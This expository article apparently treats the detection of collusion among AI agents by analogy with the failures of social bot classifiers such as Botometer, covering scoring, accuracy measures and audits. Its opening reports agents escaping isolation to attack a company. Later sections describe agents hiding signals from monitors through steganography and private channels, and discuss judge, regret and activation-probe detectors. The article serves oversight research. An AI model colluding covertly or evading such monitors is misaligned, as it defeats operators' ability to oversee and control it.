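# Detecting collusion among AI agents: lessons from the failures of social bot detection

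## What bot classifiers and collusion detectors do, and how they are scored

AI agents collude when they work together, openly or in secret, toward an end their operator did not approve. An agent here is a large language model that acts on a task with some independence, sending messages, calling software tools and making decisions, often alongside agents with other roles. A collusion detector is any method that scores agents and raises an alarm when the score is high. Such detectors are already needed. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* gives these figures from an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

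Detecting collusion among AI agents resembles an older problem, detecting social bots. A social bot is a social media account that is run by software and passes for a person, though many studies used the term for any automated account. From about 2014, researchers used classifiers to find and count such accounts on Twitter, and later audits disputed many of the counts. The most widely used academic classifier, Botometer, reduced many observations to a score, and someone then had to choose a threshold, as with today's collusion detectors.

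### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer, earlier called BotOrNot, is a free web service from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. It is a supervised classifier, so it learned to recognize bots from examples rather than from a written definition. Its developers supplied accounts already labeled "bot" or "human", and a learning algorithm identified which measurable traits separate the two groups.

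The labels came from several sources. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, began with about 15,000 bots that an earlier team had caught using a honeypot (decoy accounts that attract automated ones) and 16,000 verified human accounts. They then sorted active accounts into ten bands by score, drew 300 from each band, and labelled these 3,000 by hand with the help of four volunteers. The annotators looked at public profiles and had examples of both kinds of account, but no precise instructions. The team dropped every account labelled "undecided". Later versions added celebrities, politicians, fake followers bought from vendors and self-declared bots. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, concede that social bots have no "objective, agreed-upon, operational definition". The labels stand in for ground truth, which is knowledge of each account's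 true class that doesn't depend on the detector.

To score an account, Botometer converts its 200 most recent tweets, and recent tweets that mention it, into more than 1,000 numbers called features. These fall into six classes: the profile (the age of the account, the digits in its screen name), the accounts it exchanges retweets and mentions with, the shape of those networks, timing, language, and sentiment. There are so many features because Varol and colleagues summarised most traits with eight statistics each. For example, they summarised the gaps between an account's tweets by their minimum, maximum, median, mean and four other statistics.

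The features then go to a random forest. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features that ends in a label, and a random forest is a collection of trees, each trained on a different random portion of the data. Botometer's forest had 100 trees. The raw score is the share of trees that label the account a bot, so 83 trees out of 100 give a score of 0.83.

Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, changed this design for the fourth version because different traits give away spammers and fake followers. They kept one general forest and added a specialised forest for each kind of bot. The system uses the score from the most confident forest. If the general forest gives an account 0.2, its confidence that the account is human is 0.8, so a fake-follower forest would override it with a score of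 0.9 but not with 0.6. A last step rescales the chosen score.

An account that scores 0.7 looks more bot-like than one that scores 0.3, but the score is not a 70% probability that the account is a bot. Since Botometer's third version, its website has shown scores from 0 to 5 to discourage people from reading them as probabilities. Botometer does not set a threshold, so anyone who wants to list or count bots has to choose one. Yang and colleagues report that published studies most often use 0.5, though some use 0.7 or 0.8. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, cites thresholds from 0.25 to 0.76.

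Botometer's developers measured its accuracy mainly by five-fold cross-validation. They trained it on four fifths of the labelled accounts, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing. The test accounts therefore came from the same collections as the training accounts, which made the test easier than one on new kinds of accounts.

The live service depended on Twitter's data. Lookups fell to zero by early July 2023 as Twitter tightened access, according to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026). The tool returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which is mainly an archive of old scores. It can still compute a new score if the user supplies the data, according to the catalogue entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*.

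### Kinds of collusion detector

Collusion needs at least two parties, so the usual unit for scoring it is the episode, one complete run of a group of agents on a task. The committee task in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) is typical. Between three and eight agents discuss a case in public for four rounds and then vote between two options. The evidence supports one option, but a hidden subset of the agents has private instructions to get the other chosen. If there are two or more colluders, they also share a private channel. The detector has access to neither the instructions nor the channel.

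The most direct approach is to have another language model read the transcript. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to rate the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for collusion and give its reasons, and averages the rating over three wordings of the request. Anyone with the messages can use this method, but it can miss collusion because agents may make agreements where the judge can't see them, or hide signals in ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography. In a blackjack scenario from NARCBench, the benchmark in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a card-counting agent tips off its partner through table talk, using a code the two made up beforehand.

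Other detectors ignore the agents' messages and look at what the agents did and who gained. *Colosseum* uses regret, which is the reward an agent could have had from its best available action, with everyone else's actions held fixed, minus the reward it actually got. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the coalition. If the outsiders fell short by 6 points on average and the coalition by 2, the advantage is 4. A measure like this can detect collusion that left no trace in the messages, and it stays low when agents plot in text but never act on the plan. However, the task must have an explicit objective from which to compute rewards, and Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows who is in the coalition. A high advantage also doesn't establish intent, since a subgroup can come out ahead for innocent reasons.

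An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than on the text itself. Rose and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard two-class model, to activations from colluding and honest agents. The fitted weights define a direction *d*, and an agent with activations *z* gets the score *z* · *d*, which measures how far its activations lie toward the colluding side.

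That yields one score per agent, but detecting collusion also requires a single score for the group. Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0. One rule takes the highest score, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. If all four agents score around 2, perhaps because the case they are discussing is about fraud, the first rule still gives a high number and the second gives nearly zero. The second rule is safer when the topic raises everyone's scores, but worse when all four agents are colluding. A third rule ignores the individual scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, on the theory that sending and decoding hidden signals changes how an agent processes the shared conversation. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every size of colluding group and every strength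 of signal.

An error rate also depends on whether it is counted per agent or per episode. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest agents, and an alarm goes off when any member of a group of five is flagged, about 5% of honest episodes will trigger the alarm (1 − 0.99⁵), assuming the errors are independent.

### The accuracy measures

Every detector described so far produces a score and compares it to a threshold, so the same few measures apply to all of them. The invented counts below show the results of one detector, at one threshold, on two sets of episodes that differ only in how many collusive episodes they contain.

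| | Balanced test | Collusion rare |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive episodes | 1,000 | 10 |
| … flagged (true positives) | 900 | 9 |
| … missed (false negatives) | 100 | 1 |
| Honest episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| … flagged (false positives) | 50 | 50 |
| … not flagged (true negatives) | 950 | 950 |
| **Base rate** | 50% | 1% |
| **Recall** | 90% | 90% |
| **False positive rate** | 5% | 5% |
| **Precision** | 95% | 15% |
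| **AUROC** | 0.925 | 0.925 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the true share of positive cases in the population where the detector is used. Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, 900 out of 1,000 in the first column. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 50 out of 1,000. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, 900 out of 950 in the first column and 9 out of 59 in the second. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within one class, so they don't depend on the mix of classes. Precision does, because its denominator includes flagged cases from both classes. When collusive episodes become a hundred times rarer, true alarms fall from 900 to 9 while false alarms stay at 50. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the same point with 20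 cases.

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is normally calculated from the full range of scores, but the table allows a simple version in which flagged episodes score 1 and the rest score 0. The first column gives a million pairs of one collusive and one honest episode. The collusive episode scores higher in 855,000 of them (900 × 950) and the two tie in 140,000, so AUROC is 0.855 + 0.07 = 0.925. The second column gives only 10,000 pairs. The collusive episode scores higher in 8,550 and the two tie in 1,400, so AUROC is again 0.925.

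AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning whatever the balance of classes, as *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out, so its constancy is not a flaw. It measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones. Someone who has to investigate alarms needs to know how many of them will turn out to be real, and that can't be worked out from AUROC without a threshold and a base rate.

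Studies of collusion often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold so that at most 1% of negative episodes raise an alarm, and report the share of positive episodes detected. Recall is therefore measured at a threshold that someone could use, though precision still depends on the base rate.

Even specialists confuse the names of these measures. Botometer also gives a Complete Automation Probability, which combines the score with an assumption about how common bots are on Twitter. Yang and colleagues explain it with a threshold of 0.96, above which 10% of accounts carry the label "human", and they call this a false positive rate of 10%. By the usual definition, it is one minus precision. This mistake can go unnoticed on a balanced test set because the two measures are close. In the first column of the table, the false positive rate is 5.0% and one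 minus precision is 5.3%, while in the second column they are 5% and 85%.

### Where the two problems match and where they differ

Bot classifiers and collusion detectors both try to detect something that nobody can observe directly. A profile does not show whether a person or a program runs the account, and every message in a colluding group may look harmless on its own. Both therefore rely on traces that tend to accompany bots or collusion, but innocent cases can leave the same traces. Dependable labels are scarce in both fields. Bot researchers relied on annotators' opinions and convenience samples, while collusion researchers mostly stage collusion by instructing some agents to collude. The behavior to be detected can also change. Bot makers changed tactics to escape detection, and agents that know of a monitor may try to avoid it. Even if they don't, a developer can replace the underlying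 model, and a probe fitted to the old one must then be validated again.

The main difference between bot classifiers and collusion detectors is how much data they can access. Botometer worked from a sample of public tweets, under limits that Twitter set and later tightened. The operator of a group of agents can keep every message, tool call and instruction, except those in private channels that agents build for themselves, as they did in July 2026.

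An operator can also rerun an episode. Nakamura and colleagues compare the same tasks with and without a secret channel between two agents. Rose and colleagues note that, in their committee scenarios, one could in principle test whether a communication caused a harmful action by removing it and rerunning the episode. Nobody could rerun an election campaign on Twitter without the suspected bots. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so a single rerun is weak evidence, but an operator can do many.

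Activations are a third kind of evidence, with no counterpart in bot research. Oxford Engineering notes that developers can read their own models' activations, as can anyone who runs a model with openly available weights. A company that rents a closed model through an online interface generally cannot.

These advantages also depend on one party running all the agents. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) assumes instead that the agents belong to different organisations and that the monitor has no access to the models. Such a monitor sees little beyond the agents' outward behaviour, which is roughly the position the bot researchers were in.

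## Why counts of social bots were too high and kept changing

Researchers counted bots by choosing a threshold and adding up the accounts, or the tweets, that scored above it. In four such counts from 2016 to 2019, the bot share ranged from under a tenth to two thirds of the accounts or tweets studied. The results differed partly because the studies measured different things, but later audits found that most of the accounts labeled as bots in such counts belonged to people.

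### Four published counts

Varol and colleagues made the broadest estimate, that 9% to 15% of active English-language accounts were bots. They collected about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept the roughly 14 million accounts that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and averaged one a day during those months. They separated bots from humans at the score threshold that was most accurate on labelled accounts. A model trained only on the older honeypot bots gave 9%, while models trained only on the team's own hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15%.

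The range therefore shows how much the estimate changed when the team used different examples of bots. It doesn't account for the classifier's errors. On the extended set of labelled accounts, the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of the humans and missed 11% of the bots. Borderline cases were more common among the hand-labelled accounts than on Twitter at large, so the error rate on Twitter was probably lower. Still, a false positive rate near 15% could have produced the whole estimate even if Twitter had no bots.

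*Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016) attributed about a fifth of the tweets on that election to bots. Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets from 2.8 million accounts. Twitter's limits on data requests made it impossible to score every account, so they scored the 50,000 most active. Of these, 7,183 (14%) scored above 0.5 and were counted as bots, and they had posted about 18.5% of the group's tweets. Bessi and Ferrara applied both percentages to the whole discussion, which gave 400,000 bots and 3.8 million bot tweets. They did not test whether bots were equally common among the other 98% of accounts.

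*Bots in the Twittersphere*, a Pew Research Center report by Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018), gave the highest figure. It examined 1.2 million tweets from the summer of 2017 that linked to 2,315 popular websites, and estimated that suspected bots had posted 66% of the links. This is a share of links, not of accounts, and a few busy accounts can post many links. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to news sites. The report also counted harmless automated accounts as bots, such as one that announces new titles on Netflix.

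Pew Research Center counted an account as a bot if its Botometer score was above 0.43, a lower threshold than most studies used. Pew's *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5* (2018) reports that a threshold near 0.43 gave the highest accuracy on 206 accounts that a third party had coded. Several readers then tested their own accounts and found that they scored above the threshold. In an interview about the study, Pew accepted that such errors occurred, but said it had tuned the threshold for an overall estimate and not for judging individuals. When Pew removed verified accounts, many of which belong to news organisations, the share of links from bots barely changed.

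In a 2019 article in *Political Communication*, Keller and Klinger reported that bots made up 7.1% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties before the 2017 federal election campaign and 9.9% during it. The later figure implied about 83,000 bots among 838,026 followers. Their threshold of 0.76 for classifying an account as a bot was unusually strict, which should have made false alarms rarer.

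### What the auditors found

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) checked the German figure. Keller and Klinger had not shared their data and, by Gallwitz and Kreil's account, could not supply one credible example of a social bot. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore repeated the study in May 2019. They downloaded the followers of the seven parties, kept the 521,991 that had tweeted at least once, and applied the same threshold of 0.76. Of these accounts, 270,572, or 51.8%, scored above it. That is five times the share Keller and Klinger had reported for the campaign 20 months earlier. A different rule about which followers to include can't explain the jump, because 270,572 would be 32% even of the original 838,026.

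Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, for a sample of 109 from across the range. They read each account's tweets and its exchanges with other users, looked for unusual timing, and checked which software had sent the tweets. All 109 were false alarms. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

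From this they concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots among the parties' followers was zero. But if 2.7% of the flagged accounts had been bots, a random sample of 109 would still have had a 5% chance of containing none. That 2.7% would be about 7,300 accounts, or 1.4% of the followers, far below 51.8%.

Gallwitz and Kreil's second audit used a list from Dunn and colleagues, who had studied vaccine-related tweets from 2017 to 2019. Dunn's team had scored 5.1 million accounts, of which 197,971 (3.9%) exceeded a threshold of 0.5, and unlike most of the researchers Gallwitz and Kreil approached, they shared their list. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled every 1,500th account, 132 in total, of which eleven no longer existed. People or organisations ran 116 of the remaining 121 accounts, with no sign of automation. They included pediatricians, a public health officer in Kampala and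 the World Association for Medical Law. Thousands of people had entered the data by retweeting an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, because the appeal contained the word "vaccinations". The other five accounts in the sample were partly or wholly automated, including one that posted job openings in science, but none tried to spread criticism of vaccines.

If the sample is typical, about 190,000 of the 198,000 "bots" were people, and Dunn and colleagues had measured exposure to the wrong accounts. This did not overturn their main conclusion that bots played only a limited part in what users saw.

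Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. It gave 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that Botometer's developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Botometer did worse on other groups in May 2019, flagging 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots.

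In *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) also used accounts of known type, but they requested a new Botometer score for each account every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019. The 4,134 accounts they could analyse included US and German politicians, mostly self-declared bots, and the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled. These should have been easy cases, since self-declared bots don't try to hide.

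Across all the accounts, AUROC was 0.85. To see how accurate a count would be, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the data so that 15% of the accounts were bots, and applied the German study's threshold of 0.76. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2, so 41% of the flagged accounts were people and 80% of the bots went undetected. With only German politicians as the humans and the mostly self-declared bots as the bots, precision fell to 0.24 and recall to 0.1.

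Accounts' scores also changed from day to day. Of the mostly self-declared bots, 27.2% scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on at least one other. So did 13.9% of the bots that Varol and colleagues had labelled, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Another study had used a threshold of 0.25 on the Complete Automation Probability, which 37.5% of the mostly self-declared bots crossed.

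Some change in scores is inevitable because the tweets that Botometer analyzes change as an account posts more. These percentages cover three months, so fewer accounts would switch between any two given days. Some switches would also cancel out, so the total could stay steady while the accounts counted as bots changed. Such changes matter most to anyone who wants to name individual accounts as bots or repeat a study.

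### Why choosing a threshold assumes the answer

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that this way of counting would be unsound even with a better classifier. Suppose a researcher wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Bayes' rule then says to call an account with features **x** a bot only if

*p*(Bot) · *p*(**x** | Bot) > (1 − *p*(Bot)) · *p*(**x** | Human).

Here *p*(Bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots, *p*(**x** | Bot) is how often bots show those features, and *p*(**x** | Human) is how often humans do. Equivalently, the features must be more than (1 − *p*(Bot)) / *p*(Bot) times as common among bots as among humans.

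Suppose an account's features are three times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, the ratio needed to classify it as a bot is 1, so it counts as a bot. If 15% are bots, the ratio needed is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and the same account counts as human. If 1% are bots, the ratio needed is 99. To set the threshold correctly, researchers must already know *p*(Bot), the number they are trying to estimate. Researchers who expect many bots will therefore set a lower threshold, and find more bots, than researchers who expect few.

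According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the choice of threshold makes little difference only if a classifier's scores for bots and humans hardly overlap. Botometer's scores overlap a great deal. The common threshold of 0.5 would have classified 67% of the German followers as bots, instead of 51.8%.

Researchers can also make an assumption about how common bots are without noticing. Pew looked for the threshold with the highest accuracy on a coded sample, but that threshold depends on the share of bots in the sample. If bots are more common in the sample than in the study, the threshold will be too low for the study. Varol and colleagues had the same problem because they drew equal numbers of accounts from each band of scores, which made high scores much more common in their sample than on Twitter. The Complete Automation Probability assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil trace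 that figure to Varol and colleagues' upper estimate from 2017, which came from an earlier version of the same classifier.

The argument is sound for counts that nobody has checked by hand, but not as a claim that no classifier can ever help measure prevalence. A researcher may choose a strict threshold because they consider a false alarm worse than a miss, not because they believe bots are rare. Whatever the threshold, a researcher can estimate the true share of bots from the flagged share by measuring recall and the false positive rate on labelled accounts from the population under study. Most of the bot studies lacked such labelled accounts.

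### Where the errors came from

The threshold can change the direction of a finding as well as its size. Yang and colleagues compared tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple's stock. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but at 0.7 they posted a smaller share. Many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, between the two thresholds, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one threshold could have reported either result.

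Still, changes in the threshold can't explain why the German count rose from 9.9% to 51.8% or why the count in Congress fell from 47% to 0.4%. The threshold stayed at 0.76 for the German counts and at 0.5 for those in Congress.

The true share of bots in a population determines whether a count is too high or too low. The precision and recall that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured imply a false positive rate of about 2.5%. The table below applies that rate, and the 20% recall they measured, to populations with different true shares of bots.

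| True share of bots | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 8% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 20% |
| 15% | 5.1% | 59% |

With these error rates, the count is too high if fewer than about 3% of accounts are bots, and too low if more are. The count also changes little when the true share of bots changes. A population with no bots would give a count of 2.5%, and one with 15% bots would give 5.1%, a difference that a change in the false positive rate could easily hide. The rise of 2.8 percentage points reported in the German study could therefore have come from more bots or from a modest increase in the false positive rate.

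A high rate of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a count was too high. Showing that also requires evidence that bots were rare. Gallwitz and Kreil summarise two manual checks that provide some evidence of this. In a study of tweets about wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, He and colleagues inspected a random sample of 500 users and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. In a study of attitudes to vaccines, Poddar and colleagues inspected the 68 of 675 accounts that scored 0.5 or higher and found one automated account.

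Much of the overcount in the German audit came from inactive accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet received a score close to the maximum, and that long silence also raised scores. These results are surprising because the tool typically targets accounts that post constantly, but an account with few tweets gives the classifier little data. People who follow a political party often read without tweeting, so a count of followers includes many such accounts. The vaccine study could include only accounts that had tweeted about vaccines, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 3.9% of them, compared with 67% of the German followers.

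Inactivity can't have inflated the other counts in the same way, because Varol and colleagues required an average of a tweet a day, and Bessi and Ferrara scored only the most active accounts. The accounts they wrongly counted as bots probably tended to belong to busy people and institutions. When Varol and colleagues examined their false positives, they found unusually active users who retweeted a lot, promotional accounts that several people ran, people who tweeted in several languages, and people whose other apps posted to Twitter for them.

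Language also caused errors, though it is hard to establish how many. Botometer's features for wording and sentiment assume English and are meaningless for other languages, so it also offers a language-independent score that leaves them out. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested both scores on German politicians and German bots, and measured an AUROC of 0.69 with the English score and 0.76 with the language-independent one. On the mostly English accounts from Varol and colleagues, the English score did better, 0.90 against 0.86.

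Even with the right score, Botometer separated American politicians from the mostly self-declared bots better (AUROC 0.93) than it separated German politicians from the same bots (0.77). Language may not be the reason for this gap. Botometer's developers may have trained it on members of Congress, and most of the accounts it wrongly flagged were inactive. The set of German bots also had only 27 accounts.

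Counts from different years cannot be compared because the version changed, as Yang and colleagues themselves warn. The results for Congress and for the German followers moved in opposite directions over roughly the same period, so no single correction could convert old scores into new ones. In the German case, nobody knows how much of the rise came from a new version and how much from followers who fell silent after the election. Separating the two would require scoring the 2017 accounts again, but Keller and Klinger did not share their list.

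### How bot researchers replied

Botometer's developers had warned against some of this from early on. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note that the tool's website told users a fixed cutoff was "probably not the best way to think about" the score. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to label some accounts from their own data by hand and choose a threshold that limits the errors they most want to avoid, or else to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. Users who skipped these steps bear part of the blame, but they had the developers' own example to follow. Varol and colleagues, who built the tool, published a count based on a threshold, and so did Bessi and Ferrara, of whom Ferrara had helped develop it.

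Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing whole distributions of scores, such as those for tweets on two different topics, instead of counting the accounts above a threshold. This removes the need to choose a threshold but does not prevent misclassification. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that score distributions differed even among groups made up only of humans, so higher scores in one group may mean that it contains more bots or only that it contains different kinds of people.

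The fourth version of Botometer, released in 2020, was meant to be more accurate. Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 in cross-validation, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree that it performed better overall. But they add that the developers had still not made clear which kind of bot it detects, and that its training data for other languages was still inadequate. The developers also trained it on the politicians and bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's audit, so good results on those accounts reveal little about how it performs on accounts outside its training data. In May 2022 Gallwitz and Kreil found that it gave both of President Biden's accounts a bot score of 3.8 out of 5, and that a new account with one tweet still scored near the top.

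An independent test in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) suggests how far Botometer's performance could fall outside its training data. On TwiBot-20, a benchmark not on the fourth version's list of training sets, Botometer caught 30% of the bots at a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly flagged 22% of the humans. At those rates, it would label 22% of accounts as bots in a population with no bots and 23% in a population with 15% bots. Some of the benchmark's labels are wrong, but a great many would have to be for such a count to be informative.

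Ferrara nevertheless defends the published counts. From seven studies, he concludes that spam or bot accounts consistently make up 9% to 21% of the total, about 12.5% on average, and he calls these estimates reliable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ferrara co-wrote most of the studies, several used Botometer, and errors the studies share will not average out. He puts the share of spam content at 18% to 30%, although his table includes Pew's 66%. The table also lists 99.4% under accuracy or confidence for a study of the 2018 US midterm elections, but in the passage he quotes from that study, 99.4% is the share of unscored accounts that Twitter had suspended.

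*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include two of Botometer's developers, is the fullest reply to the critics. Cresci and colleagues agree with the critics that bot detection is far from solved, that no detector can catch every kind of bot, and that researchers should check a subset of results by hand and share their data. But they object to how Gallwitz and Kreil reached their verdict and how far they extended it.

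They object first to the labels. They point out that many detectors treat any partly automated account as a bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil counted people who posted to Twitter through other apps as human. They also say that the auditors treated suspended accounts inconsistently and published no rules for labelling. These criticisms are fair, and their effect can be tested. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts in the German sample that posted through Facebook, Instagram or games. Counting all eight as bots would raise precision from 0% to 7%. In the vaccine sample, counting the five automated accounts and all 11 missing ones as bots gives a precision of 16 out of 132, or 12%. Even on the definitions most favorable to Botometer, about nine in ten flagged accounts were false alarms.

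Cresci and colleagues also object that the critics tested Botometer on public figures, whose accounts social media teams often run. That is a good reason not to generalise from the results for members of Congress or Nobel laureates. The objection does not apply to the samples of 109 and 121 accounts, which Gallwitz and Kreil drew from the full lists of flagged accounts.

Cresci and colleagues' strongest point is that Gallwitz and Kreil declare the whole field of social bot research "fundamentally flawed" after examining one supervised classifier. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act in step, such as accounts that retweet the same posts at the same moments, and the audits did not test any of them. Cresci and colleagues add that some bot research has produced results that others could confirm. Platforms have used researchers' detectors to remove large numbers of malicious accounts,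 and in several cases a platform independently removed accounts that researchers had already identified.

### What the audits did not test

Gallwitz and Kreil's two samples included no accounts that Botometer had rated human, as they acknowledge for the German followers. They could therefore measure Botometer's precision but not its recall, and their estimate of zero bots depends on the assumption that Botometer does no worse than chance. If it did worse than chance on this population, bots could be more common among the 251,419 followers it rated human than among those it flagged.

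Botometer missed some kinds of bot. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil found that it rated 36% of a set of known bots from *New Scientist* as human, along with 60.7% of those listed by Botwiki, a catalogue of openly automated accounts. Ferrara reproduces a 2018 test in which Botometer's second version caught 97% of one set of fake followers but under 3% of a large botnet called the Bursty Bots. A count could therefore both include thousands of people and leave out thousands of bots. The mask study is the best evidence that Botometer did not miss bots on a large scale, because He and colleagues drew their 500 users without regard to score and found no bots among them. By the same reasoning as for the 109 accounts, this suggests that bots made up less than about 0.6% of the users in that discussion.

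Rauchfleisch and Kaiser did measure recall, but mostly on bots that announced themselves. Bots that pose as people might be harder to catch. They also calculated precision by assuming that 15% of accounts are bots, an estimate that Varol and colleagues had made with Botometer, the tool being audited. If the true share was lower, precision was worse than they reported, as the table above shows.

Gallwitz and Kreil write that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, meaning an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate public opinion. Their samples support this for the followers of German parties in 2019 and for people who tweeted about vaccines between 2017 and 2019. The evidence is weaker for accounts that disappeared before the auditors could inspect them, since Twitter may have removed some of them for being bots. An auditor can also mistake a convincing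 bot for a person, although many people in the vaccine sample used their real names and had careers that the auditors could look up.

The claim does not extend to all of Twitter. Ferrara describes a study in which Mazza and colleagues monitored a seller of Twitter accounts from June 2019 to July 2021. They identified 63,358 fake accounts for sale and uncovered four coordinated campaigns among those that tweeted in 2020. The researchers found these accounts through the seller rather than a classifier, so Botometer's errors can't explain them. Humans may have run some of the accounts, so not all are necessarily bots in the narrow sense, but they show that organised deception took place on Twitter in settings that the two audits never sampled. They don't support the estimates of 9%, 15% or 66%, because a list of accounts from one seller can't show what share of Twitter accounts were fake.

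## Deciding what counts as collusion

Bot counts also disagreed because researchers defined "bot" differently. Some meant accounts run entirely by software, some meant any account with some automation, and others meant spam or deceptive accounts, whether people or software ran them. People who build collusion detectors must similarly decide which cases count as collusion. Agents can receive an instruction to collude and refuse it, agree on a plan and never carry it out, or cause the same harm as colluding agents without communicating.

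### What "bot" meant

The word "bot" was ambiguous before Twitter existed. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) lists chatbots, hijacked computers that send spam, and programs that index websites for search engines among the things people called bots. The bots that generate web traffic are mostly indexing programs and similar tools that never talk to anyone, yet some writing about social media opens with the claim that bots generate more than half of it. Later, people also used the word for accounts with no automation. News coverage of "Russian bots" and one researcher's experiment with "bots" both included accounts that people ran by hand.

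Researchers still disagreed about what "bot" meant after the term was restricted to social media accounts. Cresci points out in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) that computer scientists tend to define bots by their technology and social scientists by their political effects. One definition quoted in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep* (2017) requires an "adversary-owned or hijacked account", so an automated weather feed could not qualify. *Exploring social bots* (2024) defines a bot as an account "automated enough to produce content and/or interact with other accounts", which would include the weather feed but leaves open how much automation is enough. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask about a person who schedules tweets with an app and a broadcaster's account that posts automatically with occasional human oversight, but nobody had set a level of automation that would decide either case.

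To see how much this matters, suppose that out of 1,000 accounts, 20 are openly automated feeds, 10 are fully automated and pose as people, 70 belong to people who schedule some of their posts, 30 are fake personas that people run by hand, and the other 870 are ordinary.

| Definition of "bot" | Accounts counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any automation | 100 | 10% |
| Poses as someone else | 40 | 4% |
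| Full automation | 30 | 3% |
| Full automation and poses as a person | 10 | 1% |

Four researchers with perfect detectors would publish four different figures, and none of them would have made a mistake.

An audit can go wrong if the auditor's definition differs from the detector's, as Cresci and colleagues said of the Botometer audits. Suppose 100 accounts use some automation, and 30 of them are fully automated. A flawless detector of any automation would flag all 100, but an auditor who counts only fully automated accounts as bots would report a precision of 30%. Cresci and colleagues advise researchers to prefer objective criteria, such as automation, and to apply them in the same way to every case. That is good advice for researchers who want comparable results, but someone who uses this detector to find fully automated accounts will still get 70 false alarms.

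### From instruction to harm

Defining collusion is mainly a matter of choosing which stage to count. Suppose an operator runs a group of agents that choose suppliers by vote, and two of them receive a hidden instruction to favour Supplier A. If the instruction counts, both are colluders from that moment, even if one turns out to be a decliner, an agent that refuses such an instruction. If the goal counts, someone has to infer what each agent is trying to achieve, because nobody can observe it directly. If the agreement counts, a message such as "I'll back A if you do" is enough. If the action counts, both agents have to vote for A, though they might have done so on the merits. If harm counts, A has to be a worse choice than the alternatives, so two agents that conspired and happened to pick the best supplier would not be colluders.

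Experimenters often label agents as colluding based on whether they were instructed to collude, because the experimenters wrote the instruction and know which agents received it. An operator looking for collusion in a working system usually has no such record.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as agents coordinating their actions in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. The collusion is secret if the agents communicate by steganography.

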